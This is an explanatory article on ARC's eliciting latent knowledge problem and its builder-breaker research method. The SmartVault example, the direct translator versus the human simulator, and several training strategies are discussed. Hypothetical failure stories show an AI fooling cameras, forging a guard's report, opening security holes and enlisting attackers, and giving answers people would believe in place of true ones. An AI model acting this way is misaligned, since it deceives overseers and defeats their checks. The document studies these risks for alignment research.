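# The builder-breaker method and the prizes in research on eliciting latent knowledge

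## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to answer straightforward questions with what it knows, even where people cannot check the answer. The knowledge is "latent" in that the model uses it internally without showing it in its output. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, posed the problem in December 2021. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described it at length, along with their own failed attempts to solve it. (Ajeya Cotra worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and collaborated with ARC on the writing.)

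ARC worked on ELK through a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the model and a "breaker" describes a case in which that training would produce a dishonest model. In January and February 2022, ARC offered prizes to outsiders who took part. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) still treats ELK as a challenge to any argument that an AI system is safe because it is honest.

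### The SmartVault

Most of the game uses one story, in which a developer builds an AI to protect a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. The developer can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so the AI operates it.

The core of the system is the predictor, a model that takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. People judge whether the outcomes in these predicted videos look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good. The design is attractive because nobody has to understand the actions, and the best plans may be far too complicated for people to follow.

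But people are judging a video. Some action sequences stop the robber, while others leave the pedestal empty with the camera still showing a diamond. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a lay account by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The search cannot distinguish such a plan from a good one because the two videos look the same.

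Christiano and colleagues favour installing more cameras and other sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable planner may find a way around any set of sensors. They think it needlessly dangerous for people to be in a perpetual race against their own security system. In their worst case, a guard sent to look is just another sensor, since the AI can incapacitate the guard and forge the guard's report.

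Their alternative starts from the predictor. The predictor must somehow have accounted for the tampering to forecast correctly that the camera will show a diamond after the robber has taken the real one. The model therefore already contains the information the developer needs, and ELK is the problem of extracting it.

### The reporter and the baseline strategy

The proposed tool is a reporter, an added part of the model that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. The developer asks it, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and rejects the plan if the answer is no, even if no one understands how the theft would have worked.

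Researchers have since built systems similar to the reporter. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues' *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). According to earlier work described in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), such systems have a related fault: they often report their own knowledge instead of the studied model's.

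The obvious plan for training a reporter, which ARC calls the baseline, is to use easy cases, since nobody can supply reliable answers for the hard ones. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything that happens and any tampering is crude enough to see. They ask the reporter only questions they can answer with confidence, and hope that it will keep answering honestly when the plans get harder. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has to model the situation, and translating that model into human language seems the natural way for the reporter to answer.

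The trouble is that two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor knows into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares them in two worlds that look identical on camera:

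| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond still there? | Human simulator: is the diamond still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took the diamond and deceived the camera | A diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes |

The training set contains safe diamonds, for which both reporters answer yes, and clumsy thefts, for which both answer no. It contains no correctly labelled example of an undetectable theft, because the people labelling it would not detect one. The two reporters therefore get the same loss (the error score that training tries to reduce), and the data do not determine which one training will find. If the people make even one labelling mistake, the human simulator gets a lower loss because it copies the mistake. If training finds the human simulator, the vault will still choose plans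 that fool people.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into a theorem. They call an answer honest if it is the value that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable, given what the agent observes. They compare the honest agent with an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the pattern of mistakes is learnable, then, under their assumptions, every agent that performs optimally across all changes of circumstance is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator is perfect in training but would err somewhere outside it, a training strategy that is indifferent between capable agents may still produce the simulator.

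In another example, an agent learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. The agent may have learned which code works or which code the engineer would approve. The difference appears only when someone submits code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem establishes only a risk of dishonesty, and only for strategies with no preference among agents that perform equally well. It may not apply to a strategy that looks inside the model or favours one kind of solution over another. ARC later devoted much of its effort to looking for such a preference.

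### Two minds as two Bayes nets

"Translate" and "simulate" are imprecise terms, and a builder and a breaker could argue over them indefinitely. ARC makes them precise with a test case, a hypothetical description of how the model and the human each represent the world. In its standard test case, both use a Bayes net.

A Bayes net is a diagram of facts and the dependencies between them. Each fact is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another when the second depends on the first. Every node comes with the probabilities of its possible values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying these gives the probability of any complete state of affairs. Take a net with three nodes: *T* (has someone tampered with the camera?), *D* (is the diamond in the room?) and *V* (does the video show a diamond?). Then

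P(T, D, V) = P(T) × P(D | T) × P(V | T, D).

Inference means fixing the nodes one has observed and computing the probabilities of the others.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two reporters can give different answers. Suppose that whenever there is tampering, the diamond is gone but the video still shows it. Without tampering, the video is accurate and the diamond survives 90% of the time. A person who puts the chance of tampering at one in a thousand sees a diamond on the video and concludes with 99.9% confidence that it is in the room. The predictor models the action sequence in detail and assigns tampering a probability of 99%. It also predicts that the video will show a diamond, but it assigns only about a 1% chance to the diamond being in the room. The direct translator reports this 1%, while the human simulator applies the person's inference to the predicted video and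 reports 99.9%.

This toy case is easy because both nets have a node for the diamond. Christiano and colleagues also describe a case where the nets differ. The human's node for the diamond's location has values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor has a node for every point in space, recording what is at that point. The direct translator must then search the points for the diamond and check which of the human's options covers its position, which is still a simple function. They admit that they can't say precisely what the translating functions should be in general, or even why such functions should exist.

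Christiano and colleagues at ARC model the predictor as a Bayes net, although they expect a real trained network to use a messy mixture of shortcuts, special-purpose models and other kinds of reasoning. They defend the simplification by arguing that a predictor could reason like a Bayes net about at least part of the world, and that a strategy meant to work for every possible predictor must work for that one too. They add that the other simple test cases they tried ran into similar counterexamples. They also think a messier predictor would probably make honesty harder to train, but they don't demonstrate this.

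### Ontology mismatch

The difference between a node for "the diamond" and millions of nodes for points in space is a mild ontology mismatch, meaning that the predictor and a human use different concepts. ARC works through a more exact example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The imagined inhabitants of this world see only the number of live cells in each large block of the grid. They explain what they see with a short list of object types, each with its typical size and movement, while the predictor tracks individual cells. An honest reporter has to match each of the inhabitants' words to the pattern of cells it refers to.

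Mismatches could also arise because the AI's model is more abstract than a person's. An AI might forecast society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a mismatch that has no simple description. They point to large language models, in which researchers could recognise some of the internal structure but little of the rest.

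Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had studied the problem of matching an AI's concepts to human ones long before ELK, and Christiano and colleagues give the institute substantial credit. Christiano and colleagues were unsure how much of ELK this problem accounts for, and wrote that it might be 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues assumes that the agent and its developers share the same set of variables, so there is no mismatch between their concepts. Training can still produce the simulator under that assumption, so shared concepts would not by itself be enough to make the baseline work.

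### What a solution has to do

ARC measures every proposal against an "unaligned benchmark", the model that a developer would train with no concern for honesty. The builder must supply a modified model that can also answer questions, and a procedure for training it. The new model must run about as fast as the benchmark and do the original task about as well. It must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

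The training must also be competitive, meaning that it uses only slightly more computation than training the same model without the safety method. Ideally, the extra computation grows more slowly than the computation needed for that ordinary training. This matters because if honesty is expensive, somebody will build a cheaper system that lacks it. The requirement rules out some otherwise attractive proposals, such as having scientists study the predictor until they understand everything it has learned.

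ARC restricts itself to a narrow version of ELK, in which the question is unambiguous and the wrong answer is unambiguously wrong. This version includes the case where a robber steals the diamond and leaves a fake, but not the case where a robber replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the diamond is still there. The model also doesn't have to teach people new concepts. Christiano and colleagues think that narrow answers may be enough for safety, since an AI that reliably keeps people safe gives them time to work out the harder questions.

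Readers questioned this restriction in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work. Cotra explained that the theft may use technology beyond human understanding, as long as people can understand that the diamond is gone. Ramana Kumar doubted that a fact could be called unambiguous if there might be no observation that would reveal it to a human. ARC replied that such cases are easy to construct, and that it had no precise definition of "no ambiguity" and didn't yet need one. Charlie Steiner worried that human judgments depend on the details of how humans model the world, and that a system under pressure to optimise may seek out exactly the cases where those details matter. ARC's restriction postpones this problem until somebody has a proposal that works in the unambiguous cases.

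### What it means for a model to "know"

A breaker has to show that the model gave a wrong answer *despite knowing better*, so something has to count as knowing. ARC offers no formal definition. It lists features which, when all of them are present, it takes as strong evidence that the model knew:

- The question is about something definite in the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and its meaning is plain both in this case and in the training examples.
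- The model's answer and the better answer are very different.
- The fact in question has effects that people can observe and roughly understand.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly where people could work out the fact for themselves, if that lowered its loss.
- The fact matters to the model's original task, so that its best output depends on it.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and the model does better at its task because of this.
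- In the case at hand, that same feature gives the model's output a better score in the real world than it would have if the wrong answer were true.

An undetectable theft from the SmartVault is an example of the problem. The predictor predicts the video correctly because something in its computation tracks the tampering, but the reporter still answers that the diamond is safe.

The list isn't a definition, and ARC doesn't treat it as one. Even if a breaker satisfied every item, the builder could still argue that the model didn't really know, and people would have to judge. The definition of honesty in Friedl and colleagues is much more precise, but it requires a model of the world whose variables match the words in the question, and they don't match when there is an ontology mismatch. ARC could use a looser standard because the proposals it had examined by 2021 all failed in cases where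 it saw little room to dispute what the model knew.

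## How a round of the builder-breaker game is played

ARC's game proceeds in rounds of five steps. Christiano and colleagues set them out with the baseline strategy as the example:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as training the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail. Here, the predictor and the human reason with different Bayes nets.
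3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to find in that test case, which is the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could find instead, which is the human simulator.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible.

In step 5, the builder may ask for more details of the scenario and look for a contradiction among them, or argue that the strategy would find the desired reporter. If the builder succeeds, the players keep the strategy and return to step 2 to test it on a new case. If the builder fails, they return to step 1 and the builder needs a new strategy. Often they first go back to step 3 so that the builder can revise the desired reporter, perhaps with an idea from the bad one.

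Step 3 requires someone to know what an honest reporter would do in the test case. ARC therefore starts with cases where this is clear, and would turn to less clear ones only after solving those.

ARC hoped the game would end in one of two ways. The builder might find a strategy that appears to work on paper, which researchers could then test in practice. Or the breaker might find a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK should be possible.

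### One failure is enough

The game has a worst-case standard: one plausible failure case is enough to reject a strategy, however unlikely the case. That is why a tidy Bayes net can serve as a test case, although nobody expects a real predictor to be one. ARC adopted the standard because it fears that a method which works on AI systems at human level may break down soon afterwards, with too little time left to find another. (Whether experiments would be a better guide is disputed.)

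In a short round in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, the builder proposes having a second AI design experiments that would expose tampering. For example, the AI might walk the developer through building an x-ray machine that shows the room is empty. The breaker replies that this AI could itself tamper and produce alarming evidence even when the diamond is safe, so such evidence would be no sign that the diamond is gone. The builder answers that exposing old tampering should take fewer steps than tampering from scratch, so the developer should worry only when a short experiment produces alarming evidence.

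The breaker now supposes that tampering that lasts 10*N* + 100 steps takes *N* steps to undo and reveal. After 200 steps of tampering, *N* is 10, and a ten-step experiment exposes the problem. After 1,100 steps, *N* is 100. But the formula also lets an AI tamper from scratch in as few as 100 steps (when *N* is 0), so an experiment of that length can't show whether the AI had already tampered with the room, and an AI that tampers for long enough can make the room look safer than one it never touched.

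The breaker has no evidence that real tampering follows this formula, but it doesn't need any, because ARC requires the builder to show that such failures are impossible. ARC itself claims only that they are possible.

### What the breaker must show

According to Christiano and colleagues, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model knows the answer is wrong. ARC judges what the model knows using an informal list of features.

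A counterexample counts only if the reporter's error is unambiguous. Suppose Alice asks Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain have nudged a neuron. A reporter that attributes the answer to chance hasn't failed, because people expect no deeper explanation. But suppose she asks him for the capital of France and he says Paris, but a machine has replaced the part of his brain that would have remembered it. If the reporter's explanation is that Bob learned the answer in school, it is plainly wrong. ARC would also reject a counterexample about whether "miasma" caused a flu outbreak, because the theory of bad air is too vague to give most such questions a definite answer.

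ARC also ignores bad reporters that ordinary techniques for discouraging odd solutions would probably remove. For example, a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", could fit training data from before 2022 as well as the direct translator does. ARC usually doesn't let the breaker win by pointing to mistakes in the labels either, although a single mistake would favour the human simulator. It thinks developers have several plausible ways to remove such mistakes, and that the problem is hard enough without them.

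The breaker usually assumes that the model learns to do exactly what its training rewards, as the human simulator does. Demski (2022), in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, treats the human simulator as one instance of a very general counterexample, in which any feedback that fits the lesson the trainer intends also fits an accurate model of the feedback process. An agent that has learned the feedback process may then try to manipulate it.

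As one remedy, Everitt and colleagues propose letting people give feedback on hypothetical situations, so that they can mark down tampering before the agent tries it. The breaker can use the same tactic again by suggesting that the agent might manipulate whoever judges those situations.

With such moves, the breaker claims that a failure is possible, not that it will happen. Demski points out that a newcomer could read the literature and conclude that researchers are sure AI agents will "wirehead", meaning seize control of their own reward signal. The breaker claims only that rewards cannot rule this out. If somebody proposed a safety plan that relied on agents wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if they don't.

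### How vague a move can be

Players rarely state a strategy or a counterexample in full. The builder might begin with a rough idea, such as labelling only the cases people feel sure about, which could be turned into many different training procedures. The breaker tries to find one counterexample that defeats them all. If that is difficult, the builder adds details, which makes the breaker's job easier because the strategy is more specific.

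Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician leaving a proof informal, believing they could formalize it. The players must be able to be more precise whenever somebody asks. If a breaker tries to fill in the details of a vague counterexample and can't, ARC takes that as a sign that it has trusted its intuitions too much.

This gives the builder some ways to respond. When the breaker represents human learning as changes to a Bayes net, the builder can name an important feature of learning that the picture omits and demand a test case that includes it. If the breaker suggests that training a network might uncover facts that human science could reach only with far more resources, the builder could try to argue that people can learn anything the network can, and go through the ways they might do it one by one.

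But a breaker could answer "no" each time the builder asks whether people could learn the fact in a particular way. ARC doesn't see how the builder would find a contradiction in those answers, and the counterexample stands until the builder does. Because the burden of proof is on the builder, a breaker can hold this position without knowing anything about what networks learn.

### Christiano's earlier failure stories

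The method goes back to Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021), in which he describes alternating between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and a plausible story about how it fails. He worries about failures in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction, and he calls such an AI "egregiously misaligned". He put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He also thought the worst case might be easier to study in some ways, since describing one way an algorithm could fail often takes less work than finding out how it behaves in practice.

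His first example, training on human feedback, has essentially the same design as the SmartVault. In the failure story, the model understands the world better than the people do. It finds a plan to gather resources unnoticed and use them to show the cameras a fake scene that looks better than any real future could.

To test the story, Christiano adds details. The AI might change configuration files in a way that opens a security hole, and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. He finds nothing in the story that contradicts what he knows about the world, so he rejects the algorithm, although he is unsure when or whether it would happen.

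Iterated amplification is meant to fix this by training AI assistants to help people evaluate plans, for example by pointing out consequences that people missed. In the breaker's next story, an AI has learned a model of physics from a vast number of videos. The model also makes valuable predictions about things that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running. But the search that produced the model was far too large for the assistants to repeat or divide among themselves, so they can't extract these hidden facts. Developers must either use the model and again face plans they can't check, or refuse to use it and fall behind their competitors.

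Christiano's third algorithm, imitative generalization, searches for a model of the world that people can understand and that also lets them predict the data. The breaker's story is that the best model describes only atoms, together with a trick for reading the camera data directly off the simulation. Suppose the search scores a model by

log P(model) + log P(data | model).

Adding facts about how atoms make up people and diamonds lowers the first term, because a longer description is less probable in advance. It doesn't change the second term, because the model already predicts the data without them. The search therefore leaves out the facts that people need.

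The builder's challenge succeeds at first. A computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself, so the story is impossible as told. Christiano then revises the story. A real AI would have to use shortcuts for some parts of the world, but its concepts could still be lower-level than human ones, or simply alien, which would cause the same difficulty. He judges that this version could probably happen and goes back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

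The example shows that step 5 can expose a bad counterexample, but also that a builder's victory is hard to keep, because the breaker may change the story and try again. If Christiano runs out of algorithms, he examines the failure stories more closely. He may add an explicit assumption about the world and discard every story that violates it, or he may try to combine the stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible, which he counts as a second way of winning.

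Christiano and colleagues also relate their method to "Methodology of foreseeable difficulties", a 2015 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They say they care more about the daily process of research than its underlying philosophy, and are more open to "weird" counterexamples that seem plausible but unlikely. They compare the method's role to that of proof in theoretical fields or experiment in empirical ones, but don't claim that it is necessary for aligning powerful AI.

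### Relatives in computer science

The method reminded a commenter on *My research methodology* of Nancy Lynch's advice on impossibility proofs in distributed computing, the study of computers that work together by exchanging messages. Lynch and her colleagues often alternated between trying to prove a task impossible and looking for an algorithm for it, switching when they got stuck. She warned against working only on the impossibility proof, because the task may turn out to be possible. The commenter saw a large difference in that most of the effort in alignment goes into finding a precise problem, whereas theorists in computer science usually already have one.

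Another commenter put Christiano's goal in logical form:

∃ proposal ∀ plausible worlds: the proposal is safe in that world.

Researchers in programming languages have a standard way to work on statements of this kind. They choose a candidate, search for a case that breaks it, and add that case to a list. Then they look for a new candidate that handles every case on the list, and repeat. They never have to deal with "there exists" and "for all" together, because they search for a breaking case with one candidate fixed, and for a new candidate using only a short, finite list of cases. ARC's 2022 contest used such a list. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry had to handle all the counterexamples so far, so that the breaker would need something new about the test case to defeat it.

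The comparison is weaker at the end of the search, because a computer program can sometimes establish that no breaking case exists, while the breaker in ARC's game can only run out of ideas, which is much weaker evidence. The best result Christiano foresaw was a convincing argument for safety rather than a proof, along with some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story. He thought experiments could still reveal problems after that.

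### Builder and breaker as partners

Demski prefers to see the game as cooperative, although the names "builder" and "breaker" suggest opponents. Both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe. The breaker guards against accepting a plan that would fail, while the builder guards against rejecting one that would work.

On this view, a good counterexample targets a proposal's central idea and rules out as many similar proposals as possible. If the breaker has only a fussy technical objection, that is good news for the builder, because it suggests the rough plan is plausible enough to be worth stating more carefully. The game thus moves from informal plans and objections to formal ones. Sometimes a breaker vaguely feels that the whole approach is doomed but can find only technical flaws. Demski thinks these are still worth reporting, since they either improve the plan or slowly eliminate its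 versions.

The builder tries to argue for safety using as few assumptions as possible, stating each one and making it as plausible as they can. The breaker can give a plausible counterexample to an assumption, or find a case that satisfies all the assumptions and still ends badly.

The game doesn't have to assume the worst case. A builder may argue that a plan will *probably* work, but must then give explicit assumptions that make the breaker's counterexamples improbable. The breaker plays as before, but can also argue that a single unlikely counterexample may suggest many more like it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan can fail in ten independent ways, each with a 2% chance. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, so the builder can't dismiss all ten just because each is unlikely.

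The title of Demski's essay refers to "deconfusion", the work of clarifying concepts that researchers use without fully understanding them. Players who try to make a plan precise keep coming back to concepts such as "agent", "optimization" and "values". Demski suggests using the game to find which of these concepts actually block a plan, and then clarifying those.

### Where plausibility ends

The game depends on someone judging whether a failure story is plausible enough. In ordinary theoretical computer science, the worst case might be a particular network on which an algorithm runs slowly, and a sceptic can ask for every node and connection. Nobody can specify a story about the world that completely. Christiano concedes that theoretical computer scientists have a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case, but he thinks the difference is usually one of degree, because they seldom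 write out the whole network either. He points to the early days of modern cryptography, when people reasoned informally about how someone might learn part of a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked Christiano how he knew that a story was compelling enough to go back to looking for algorithms. Shah noted that people had said early on that iterated amplification would struggle to translate between two languages if its human helpers knew only one, and he asked what had changed. Christiano replied that he considers a story "plausible until proven implausible", which is a low bar. He also doubted that iterated amplification had ever been free of failure stories. He remembered discussing the translation case in about 2016, but until mid-2017 he still thought it plausible that something like the scheme would work without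 too many big changes.

This history suggests that the rules are not applied mechanically. Christiano had a failure story but kept the proposal because he hoped to handle the difficulty within it. He acknowledged that there is no clean line between making big changes to an algorithm and replacing it with a new one. Returning to step 1 can therefore mean anything from repairing a proposal to starting over.

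A longer exchange followed a commenter's draft for the *Alignment Newsletter*. The commenter worried that one objection would defeat every proposal: developers can't fully control what patterns of thought an algorithm learns or how these will behave in new circumstances. Christiano answered that a story has to end with something bad happening, so this objection wasn't yet a story. He would first say what kind of model the training had produced, and why it behaved well in training but might kill people in other situations. Then he would try to refute the story, for instance by showing that some other model would do better in training.

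The commenter offered a template in which developers train a model for some task and fail to consider a certain circumstance. The model learns a rule of thumb that works everywhere except in that circumstance, which then arises in the real world. The commenter asked whether that wasn't plausible. Christiano said that he starts roughly there, but would then ask what about the rule and the circumstance leads to disaster.

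He agreed that deciding when to stop asking takes discretion. The claim that "the algorithm fails and people die" has too little detail, but a complete account would have to specify every one of a model's billion parameters. He adds detail wherever the story looks doubtful, does this a limited number of times, and then accepts that the story seems plausible enough. The commenter replied that they still couldn't reproduce these intuitions, but said this was a comment on their own abilities, not on the method's quality.

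The ELK report's version of the game leaves less room for this problem. The commenter's template would fail at step 4, because it describes no particular bad reporter and doesn't explain why one would do well in training. A breaker who offers the human simulator does both, and other people can check the reasoning, though they can't check in the same way whether a predictor could work as the test case supposes.

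Another commenter on *My research methodology* asked how plausible a failure story must be to count against a scheme. With a loose standard, the method approaches "ordinary paranoia", which rejects a scheme for any failure that is logically and physically possible. With a strict one, it comes close to asking only whether failure is the most likely outcome. Christiano saw a spectrum and no need to draw a firm line. He was content for the best remaining failure story to become less and less plausible as the algorithms improved, until it was obviously implausible. This is a reasonable way to direct research, but it doesn't settle disagreements about whether a particular story is plausible enough.

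In a later review, Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, praised the essay highly but said that it takes judgment to decide whether a failure story is plausible and whether an algorithm is precise enough or "sufficiently doomed". When researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) played both roles, they could settle these questions among themselves. In the 2022 contest they had to judge other people's work, and ARC later admitted that many of these judgments had been "fuzzy".

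## The strategies and counterexamples in ARC's 2021 report

The baseline strategy fails because its training set contains only human judgments about videos and actions, and a reporter that imitates those judgments gets a perfect score. A builder can change the data so that imitation scores worse, or keep the data and add a penalty that is larger for the imitator. Christiano and colleagues tried changing the data first. Almost every new strategy forced the breaker to assume something more about the world, and by early 2022 these assumptions formed a list that any further proposal had to work under.

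### A human operator labels the plans

In this strategy, a trusted human operates the vault's machinery, tries to fool other people watching the video, and then labels what happened. This person can label a hard case reliably because they caused it.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 vulnerabilities that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone exploited them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer makes the same mistake, and training now penalizes it. The direct translator answers correctly unless the operator's trick fools the predictor too.

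The breaker responds with a bad reporter that simulates the observer better. The observer could have understood the trick if the operator had explained it, so the human's model of the world can represent it. The reporter can do the best inference it can in that model, in effect simulating an observer who checks all 100 vulnerabilities. If the predictor could predict that the video would look normal, it must have identified the vulnerability, and a reporter that searches the human's model equally hard would identify it too. The bad reporter is then wrong only where the predictor is also wrong. The direct translator is wrong in those cases too, so the training data can't distinguish the two reporters.

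These strategies fail when the AI's plans exploit a fact that is entirely missing from the human's model. The report's example is a property of transistors that can corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to a person. The breaker has to assume that such facts exist, but that assumption is hard to dispute for a system meant to make plans beyond human understanding.

### AI assistants extend human knowledge

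The builder can try to supply knowledge that people lack. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean everything people do to improve their understanding of the world, from reading books to running experiments. AI assistants could make this much faster, helping an operator devise and label tampering that nobody could have understood before. A reporter limited to the old human model would mislabel that tampering.

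Nobody knows how to train such assistants safely. The main proposals, such as debate and iterated amplification, rely on breaking tasks into pieces small enough for people to check. Christiano and colleagues assume in the builder's favor that one of these proposals works as well as anyone could hope, because their counterexample applies even if the assistants are honest.

The counterexample needs only a difference in cost. The predictor gets its knowledge from gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small adjustments to its parameters, and this may be a cheaper way than science to acquire some kinds of knowledge. For example, a model that can explain *why* a particular protein folds as it does might well cost much more to train than a more powerful version of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A competitive strategy can't include that extra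 expense, so people run out of money before they learn everything the predictor has learned. The bad reporter now does its best inference in the best model that people could reach within the budget.

### People adopt the best predictive model

Imitative generalization, the third algorithm in Christiano's earlier failure stories, uses gradient descent to improve people's model of the world directly. It searches for the change to their model that gives the best predictions. With AI help, people then use the improved model to operate the vault and label the results. If the search works, they get the best model that can be found with the available computation, and the resources needed to do science no longer limit them.

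The builder hopes that the search will add a theory of transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the best predictive model may have no nodes for diamonds and robbers. It could also keep the names of those nodes but change their meanings, which would be worse if nobody noticed. People could then predict the video very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room. This is the severe form of ontology mismatch, and it underlies every later counterexample in the report.

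Christiano and colleagues didn't consider it a dead end. They imagined aliens who simulate our universe and give us the program, enough computing power to run it, and the software that turns it into video. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules unaided, but might need only a few years to find which parts of the running program correspond to familiar objects. The right correspondence might be obvious once someone found it. But the researchers had no procedure for recognising the right correspondence in *any* model a breaker might propose, which is what they wanted. Without one, there are still many ways to map an alien model onto human concepts, and one of them is a human simulator.

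In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC later told entrants that better data alone probably couldn't solve ELK. It expected a solution to need a loss term that depends on the model's structure as well as its behaviour.

### Penalizing complexity

A regularizer supplies such a term. Training minimizes

answer loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. ARC assumes that the labels contain no errors, so both reporters have the same answer loss and training picks the one with the lower penalty. The builder's job is to find a penalty that is always lower for the direct translator.

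A natural strategy is to penalize complexity. The human simulator has to contain the human's whole model of the world, a method of inference, and a way to read off the video. The direct translator needs only a way to find each human concept in the predictor's state, and can leave out how the concepts relate to one another.

But the length of those recipes depends on the predictor. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor models the room as rigid bodies, the translation may be short. If it models the room as molecules, atoms or fields, the translation has more levels of description to cross and may get longer with each one. The human simulator stays the same length because the human's model hasn't changed.

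Some invented numbers show where the penalty stops working. Let the human simulator have a fixed description length *H* of 1,000,000 bits, and let the direct translator's length grow with *N*, the number of nodes in the predictor's Bayes net:

T(N) = 100,000 + 0.01N.

The penalty favours the direct translator only while T(N) is below *H*. The two lengths are equal when 0.01*N* = 900,000, or at 90 million nodes. With 10 million nodes, the direct translator takes 200,000 bits, well below *H*, so training picks it. With a billion nodes, it takes 10.1 million bits and training picks the human simulator.

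The builder can move the crossing point to a larger *N* by training a separate reporter for each narrow kind of question. A translator that only has to locate diamonds needs few recipes, while a simulator still needs the rest of the human's model to find them. If the narrow translator is a twentieth as long, the crossing moves to 1.99 billion nodes. A crossing still occurs because a T(N) that grows without limit will eventually exceed any fixed *H*, and the worst-case standard lets the breaker choose *N*.

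Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example is unrealistic and couldn't continue forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. They suspect that other kinds of mismatch could also lengthen the translation. The neural networks of 2021 already looked complicated enough inside to make translation a large task.

### Penalizing computation time

The next strategy compares running times. The human simulator has to do inference across the human's net to answer even a simple question, while the direct translator can look up a result the predictor has already computed.

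If the simulator's running time were fixed, the breaker could enlarge the predictor again until the direct translator was slower. With 10¹³ nodes, even a brief look at each relevant node takes many steps in total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the direct translator takes 10,000 + 0.001*N* steps for a predictor with *N* nodes, and the simulator always takes a million. The direct translator is then slower once the predictor has more than 990 million nodes.

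But the simulator in the report does the best inference it can, which may take a lot of computation. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's inference, and this advantage may increase as the predictor grows. Suppose the simulator takes 1,000,000 + 0.002*N* steps. The direct translator is then faster for every *N*, so there is no crossing point.

To restore the crossing, the breaker assumes that the inference problems in training are fairly easy. Some inference is hard, such as working out the message behind an encrypted text, but the direct translator would probably fail on that too, so asking about it wouldn't give honesty an advantage. The builder needs questions that take a lot of computation to answer by reasoning from the video, but little for a model that already represents what happened. Direct translation also has to save more time than any other shortcut the simulator could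 take.

ARC didn't know how to produce such questions, but it had no argument that they couldn't exist. It wrote that this counterexample left "much more hope" than all the previous ones, and it listed the search for a clever dataset as an open line of research. The builder might not need honesty to be the policy that takes the least computation overall. ARC thought that the hardest part of the problem would be solved if the reporter that took the least computation used direct translation as one of its internal steps.

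### Penalizing late-computed variables

The predictor computes the video last, since no further computation is needed once the prediction is made. A human simulator needs that video, while an honest reporter can use an earlier result, such as the location of the diamond. A reporter that depends on the very end of the computation is therefore suspicious.

In one example, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips much later in full view. If the predictor processes events in order, the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor reaches the theft. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor reaches the end of the video, because its answer depends on whether a person would find out. The builder therefore penalizes the reporter for all the computation used to produce each predictor activation it reads. The penalty also covers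 the reporter's own computation, since the reporter could otherwise read only the earliest inputs and recompute everything else without penalty.

When the predictor is huge, a reporter saves a lot of computation by reading from the beginning and stopping as soon as it can settle the answer. An honest reporter would say that the diamond is safe only when it finds a good argument that it *is* safe. A reporter would use less computation if it also stopped when it found an argument that the human will *believe* the diamond is safe.

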